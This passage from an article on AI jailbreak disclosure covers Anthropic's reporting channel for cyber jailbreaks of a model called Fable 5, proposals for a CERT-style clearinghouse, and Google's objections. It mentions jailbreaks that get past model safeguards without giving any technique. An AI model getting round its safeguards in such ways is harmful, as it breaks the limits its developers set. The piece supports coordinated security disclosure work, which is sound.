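After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic opened a more permissive channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. It pays no reward, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome this and want the same for weapons-related jailbreaks. They think outside pressure explains the difference between Anthropic's two programmes better than the severity of the risks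 does.

They ask developers to publish their grading rubrics, accept reports all year and limit confidentiality to harmful outputs and full prompts. Researchers could then describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period, and could tell governments and other developers sooner. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them consistently and notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time. They would base it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988.

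Such a body might have helped in June, when Anthropic said it had only "verbal evidence" of the jailbreak. Everyone involved could have worked from the same report, with a severity rating from someone other than Anthropic, Amazon or the White House. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and would probably benefit from more outside testing, but readers can easily check the gaps he and Barton-Cooper describe against the companies' published rules.

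Google objects that jailbreaks don't suit disclosure programmes because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's new classifier took less than three weeks, which supports their claim, at least for a single technique. In July 2026 researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI models to the CERT Coordination Center. Developers can still choose whether to respond to these reports.
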